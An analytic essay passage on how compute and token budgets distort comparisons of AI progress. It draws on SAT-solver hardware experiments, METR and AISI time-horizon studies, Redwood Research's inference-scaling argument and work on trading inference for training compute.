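SAT researchers have made this comparison by varying the hardware instead of the budget. A faster computer does more work before the time limit, so using one is roughly like extending the limit on a slower machine. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares old solvers on a new computer with new solvers on an old one. Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003) ran on a 2019 server, while Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019) ran on a 1999 machine with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

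The researchers also ran each group on the other computer, which fills in all four cells. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average of the three | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average of the three | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. The two teams tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one solver in the team had solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

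New hardware alone added 37 problems to those that at least one solver in the group could solve, and new algorithms alone also added 37. Together they added 111, so a third of the gain appeared only when both changed. In the averages, the share that needed both is larger, and hardware accounts for 20% to 70% of the gain, depending on whether hardware or algorithms are counted first. A single percentage for hardware's contribution would therefore mean very little here.

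The overlap arises because some programs make much better use of a fast machine than others. Grasp solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and only 76 on the 2019 one, while siege went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, the winner of the field's 2019 contest, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other two solvers on its team. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its data structures and tuning suit modern hardware. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore comes from making better use of the hardware of the time.

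The winner also depends on which programs are compared. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote his own versions of solvers from several periods, so differences in programming skill affect the comparison less. With a program that simplifies the problems beforehand, his version of the older search method, DPLL, solved 4 problems on the old computer and 45 on the new one. His version of its successor, CDCL, which learns a new rule from each dead end, solved 31 on the old computer and 104 on the new one. The old method on new hardware therefore beat the new method on old hardware by 45 to 31.

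Some design choices probably favoured one side. Fichte and colleagues left out parallel solvers, so the new server's extra processor cores gave it no advantage. Both computers ran modern operating systems, which may have helped the old programs. The researchers also chose the problems after trial runs, to get a set that was neither too hard for the old solvers nor too easy for the new ones, and they excluded recent contest problems that were too large for the old computer. They warn that the result may not hold for other problems.

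Working copies of old solvers were also hard to find. The source code of siege seems to be lost, and another well-known solver, BerkMin, wouldn't run on a modern system. AI testers face a similar problem when a company withdraws an old model. If they ran it at a large budget while it was available and kept the log, they can still compare it with later models at any smaller budget.

### Time horizons at two budgets

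Many claims about the speed of AI progress rest on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method. METR pays skilled people to do each task, takes a typical time from their successful attempts, and runs the agent six times on the same task. It then fits a logistic curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *h*. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

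p(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/h₅₀)^β),

where h₅₀ is the 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/β).

AISI estimates that the best current models in its study have an 80% horizon on its hacking tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A tester who raised the budget by that much between two releases would therefore see a sevenfold rise, even if the models were equally good. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the larger budget alone would look like 13 months of progress.

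The budget also changes the measured speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the past year.

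The two trends have different slopes because the factor by which extra tokens multiply a model's horizon has been growing. On the illustrative rates above, it would have risen from about 2.4 to 7 in a year. AISI's explanation is that newer models make better use of extra tokens. The 2.5-million-token limit probably also restricts newer models more. AISI roughly estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens, so a model that could do a ten-hour task may run out before finishing. The trend at that budget then partly measures how fast the number of tokens models need for a task is falling.

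METR tries to avoid this problem by giving agents enough tokens. It limits tokens and time in its runs, then checks whether the token budget was sufficient. That check matters more as horizons grow. METR estimates GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Under AISI's power law, a 16-hour task needs roughly four to seven times as many tokens as a task at GPT-5's horizon, so a limit that was ample for GPT-5 could be too small for a newer model.

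Raising the token limit for newer models doesn't inflate the trend if the older models had stopped improving by the end of their runs, because more tokens would barely have changed their horizons. If the older models were still improving, some of the measured progress comes from the larger budget. Readers could tell which case applies if every published horizon came with its token limit and the slope of the curve at that limit.

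Comparing METR's 50% horizons with AISI's 80% ones can't show whether AI is better at software or at hacking, because the tasks, budgets and success rates all differ.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve for several reasons, which matter differently to users. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them.

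Across successive models, reach improved on all five benchmarks of the main experiment and on AISI's hacking tasks, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the hacking tasks. Reliability improved on all of them except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The claim that new models can do more is therefore a safer generalisation than the claim that they need fewer tokens.

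Newer models might look less efficient than they are because they solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis on tasks that every model could solve, and found the same overall pattern.

The distinction between reach and reliability is less secure. A model that solves a task 20% of the time passes the two-success rule only about a quarter of the time, while a successor that solves it 50% of the time passes 81% of the time. The successor would often get credit for a new task when it had only become more consistent at an old one. This distinction hardly matters to someone who can run only a few attempts, but someone who can run hundreds could already do the task with the old model.

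If model B were the successor to model A, reach would have improved and efficiency worsened. B solves three tasks that A doesn't, but needs three to four times as many tokens on the six that both solve. A tester using 1 million tokens would correctly report a decline from 50% to 30%, and one using 50 million would correctly report a rise from 60% to 90%, but neither comparison would show both changes.

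Averages also hide tasks that got worse. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, and says a detailed analysis is forthcoming. Some of these declines could be due to chance. If two equally good models each solve a task half the time and each attempt it five times, the newer one will have fewer successes 38% of the time. But if even a tenth of tasks really got worse, a firm that relies on an agent for one job should test the new model on that job before switching.

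### When the newer model has the smaller budget

Mismatched budgets can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. In the four-cell example, the new model scores about 55% at 5 million tokens, the same as the old one at 10 million. A table that gave only those two scores would show no improvement.

Brown's example of GPT-5.5 is a milder case. The newer model was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at maximum settings but, he says, substantially better at equal reasoning time. The small gap is the right figure for someone who wants the best available answer, however much compute it takes, but not for judging how much the model improved.

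OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* supports part of this account. It reports that GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens on three coding evaluations, including SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, and an internal set of tasks with a median human time of 20 hours. Such a claim doesn't need matched budgets, because a model that is ahead with fewer tokens should stay ahead with as many tokens as its rival, unless it tends to spoil correct answers by working longer. We would still need the curves to know the size of the lead at equal tokens.

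### Larger tasks or more spending per task

AI agents now use far more compute per task than they did two years ago, which could mean that progress depends on spending that can't keep growing. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the rise has two causes with very different implications. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, or they may be using more compute on tasks of the same size.

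The way to tell them apart is to divide the cost of the AI by the cost of a person:

f = c / (w·h),

where *c* is what the agent spends on the task, *h* is the human working time and *w* is the hourly wage. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and an old model does a one-hour task for $5, so *f* is 5%. If a new model does a ten-hour task for $50, its spending has risen tenfold but *f* is still 5%. The gain comes from doing larger tasks, and another like it wouldn't make the AI any less competitive with a person. If the new model needs $500 for the ten-hour task, *f* has risen to 50%. Another step like that would make the AI five times as expensive as the person.

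Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from a rising *f*. It expects an agent's cost to grow in proportion to task length, as a person's does, up to some point, after which returns diminish. Beyond that point, doubling the length of task an agent can complete might take eight times the compute, for example, in fields where answers are easy to check. Better models reach this point at longer tasks.

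The post's charts use invented data, and it presents its view of 2025 as a suspicion. In that view, most of the year's progress came from AI doing larger tasks at a similar cost relative to human labour, with some exceptions. The post therefore disputes Ord's concern that gains from inference compute bring AI closer to costing more than human labour. One probable exception is AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which likely came in part from much higher spending relative to human cost.

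AISI's figures allow a rough test. Raising the budget 20-fold increased the 80% horizon sevenfold. If token use on the longest tasks rose in proportion to the budget, *f* nearly tripled, so the gain came partly from larger tasks and partly from inference scaling. At that rate, using eight times the tokens would increase task length about fourfold, which is worse than a person's one-to-one rate but much better than Redwood Research's example of poor returns.

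The level of *f* matters too. In AISI's earlier tests at 50 million tokens, no attempt cost more than $60. Paying a person $100 an hour for a 14-hour task would cost $1,400, so $60 is about 4% of the human cost. If the newest models cost about the same to run, spending per task could rise more than twentyfold before a person became cheaper. Spending can't rise forever, but these numbers give no reason to think it is about to stop rising.

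A commenter on the post proposed a simpler check, which is whether the cost of running the agents doubles faster than their time horizons do. If both double every four months, *f* is constant. If cost doubles every three months and the horizon every four, *f* doubles every year and would rise from 4% of human cost to parity in a little under five years. METR and AISI could run this check by publishing the cost of successful attempts near each model's horizon.

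### Trading inference compute for training compute

Comparing models at the same inference budget still doesn't show why the newer one is better. Its developer may have found better methods or used more compute to train it. A model trained with less compute can also make up some of the difference by using more compute at inference.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. The study comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, though the study doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. It groups published results by training compute and compares how many tokens the best models in each group need to reach the same score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard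 science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score for which models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference between the two token counts at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but they differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 10 to 100 times more inference compute.

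Token counts also overstate the extra computation, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token. If its developers had cut the model's size and its training data by the same factor, it would have about a third as many parameters. Fourteen times the tokens would then take about 4.5 times the operations.

The groups mix models from different companies and dates, so better methods could explain part of the difference. A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller model on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per extra token on tau2-bench. The trade-off between training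 compute and inference compute therefore differs by task, and because scores level off, the smaller model cannot reach some scores with any amount of inference.

Ruiloba Portilla found that, from one half-year to the next, curves moved upward and, on most benchmarks, models could use more tokens before their scores peaked. But the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that newer models gain more from additional compute, probably because the two used different tests. Ruiloba Portilla relied largely on questions with short answers, where strong models start close to the maximum score and have little to gain. AISI's clearest results come from long tasks in which an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes.

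A tester would have to match training compute as well as inference compute to credit a new model's lead to better methods. Outsiders can do this for open models with published training figures. They can't do it for most leading models, so a claim of "algorithmic progress" based only on benchmark scores is partly a guess about how much training compute the developer used.

### Which claims hold at matched budgets

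The broad claim that AI models have improved quickly still holds. At a constant 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI's cyber horizons still doubled every 4.7 months, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark under one shared protocol. Larger budgets can't explain those gains, so they can't account for all recent progress.

A precise doubling time is harder to defend because AISI's budget effect is larger for newer models, which changes the trend's slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds, however, that the doubling time is quite robust to errors in the human times. METR times tasks using only people's successful attempts, which is the same error as averaging a solver's runtime over only the problems it solved. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47% but changed doubling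 times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by a similar factor does not change the slope.

Equal doublings of a time horizon can also reflect unequal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A constant doubling time across both ranges would hide an acceleration in the underlying ability.

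The curves support claims that costs are falling, but not the claimed size of the fall. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index and found that the cost of running the index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Weighting the estimates by their precision gave a factor of 32,000, which dropped to 27 after excluding one score level distorted by an early and very expensive reasoning model. All three factors measure the cost of reaching a fixed score, so people who always want the best model could still face rising bills.

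A claim that one system is some number of times faster or more efficient than another can also hold if it names the target and the resource. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The resource is human working time, so the speed-up would be the same even if Fable 5 had used ten times as many tokens. The figure also comes from a single task.
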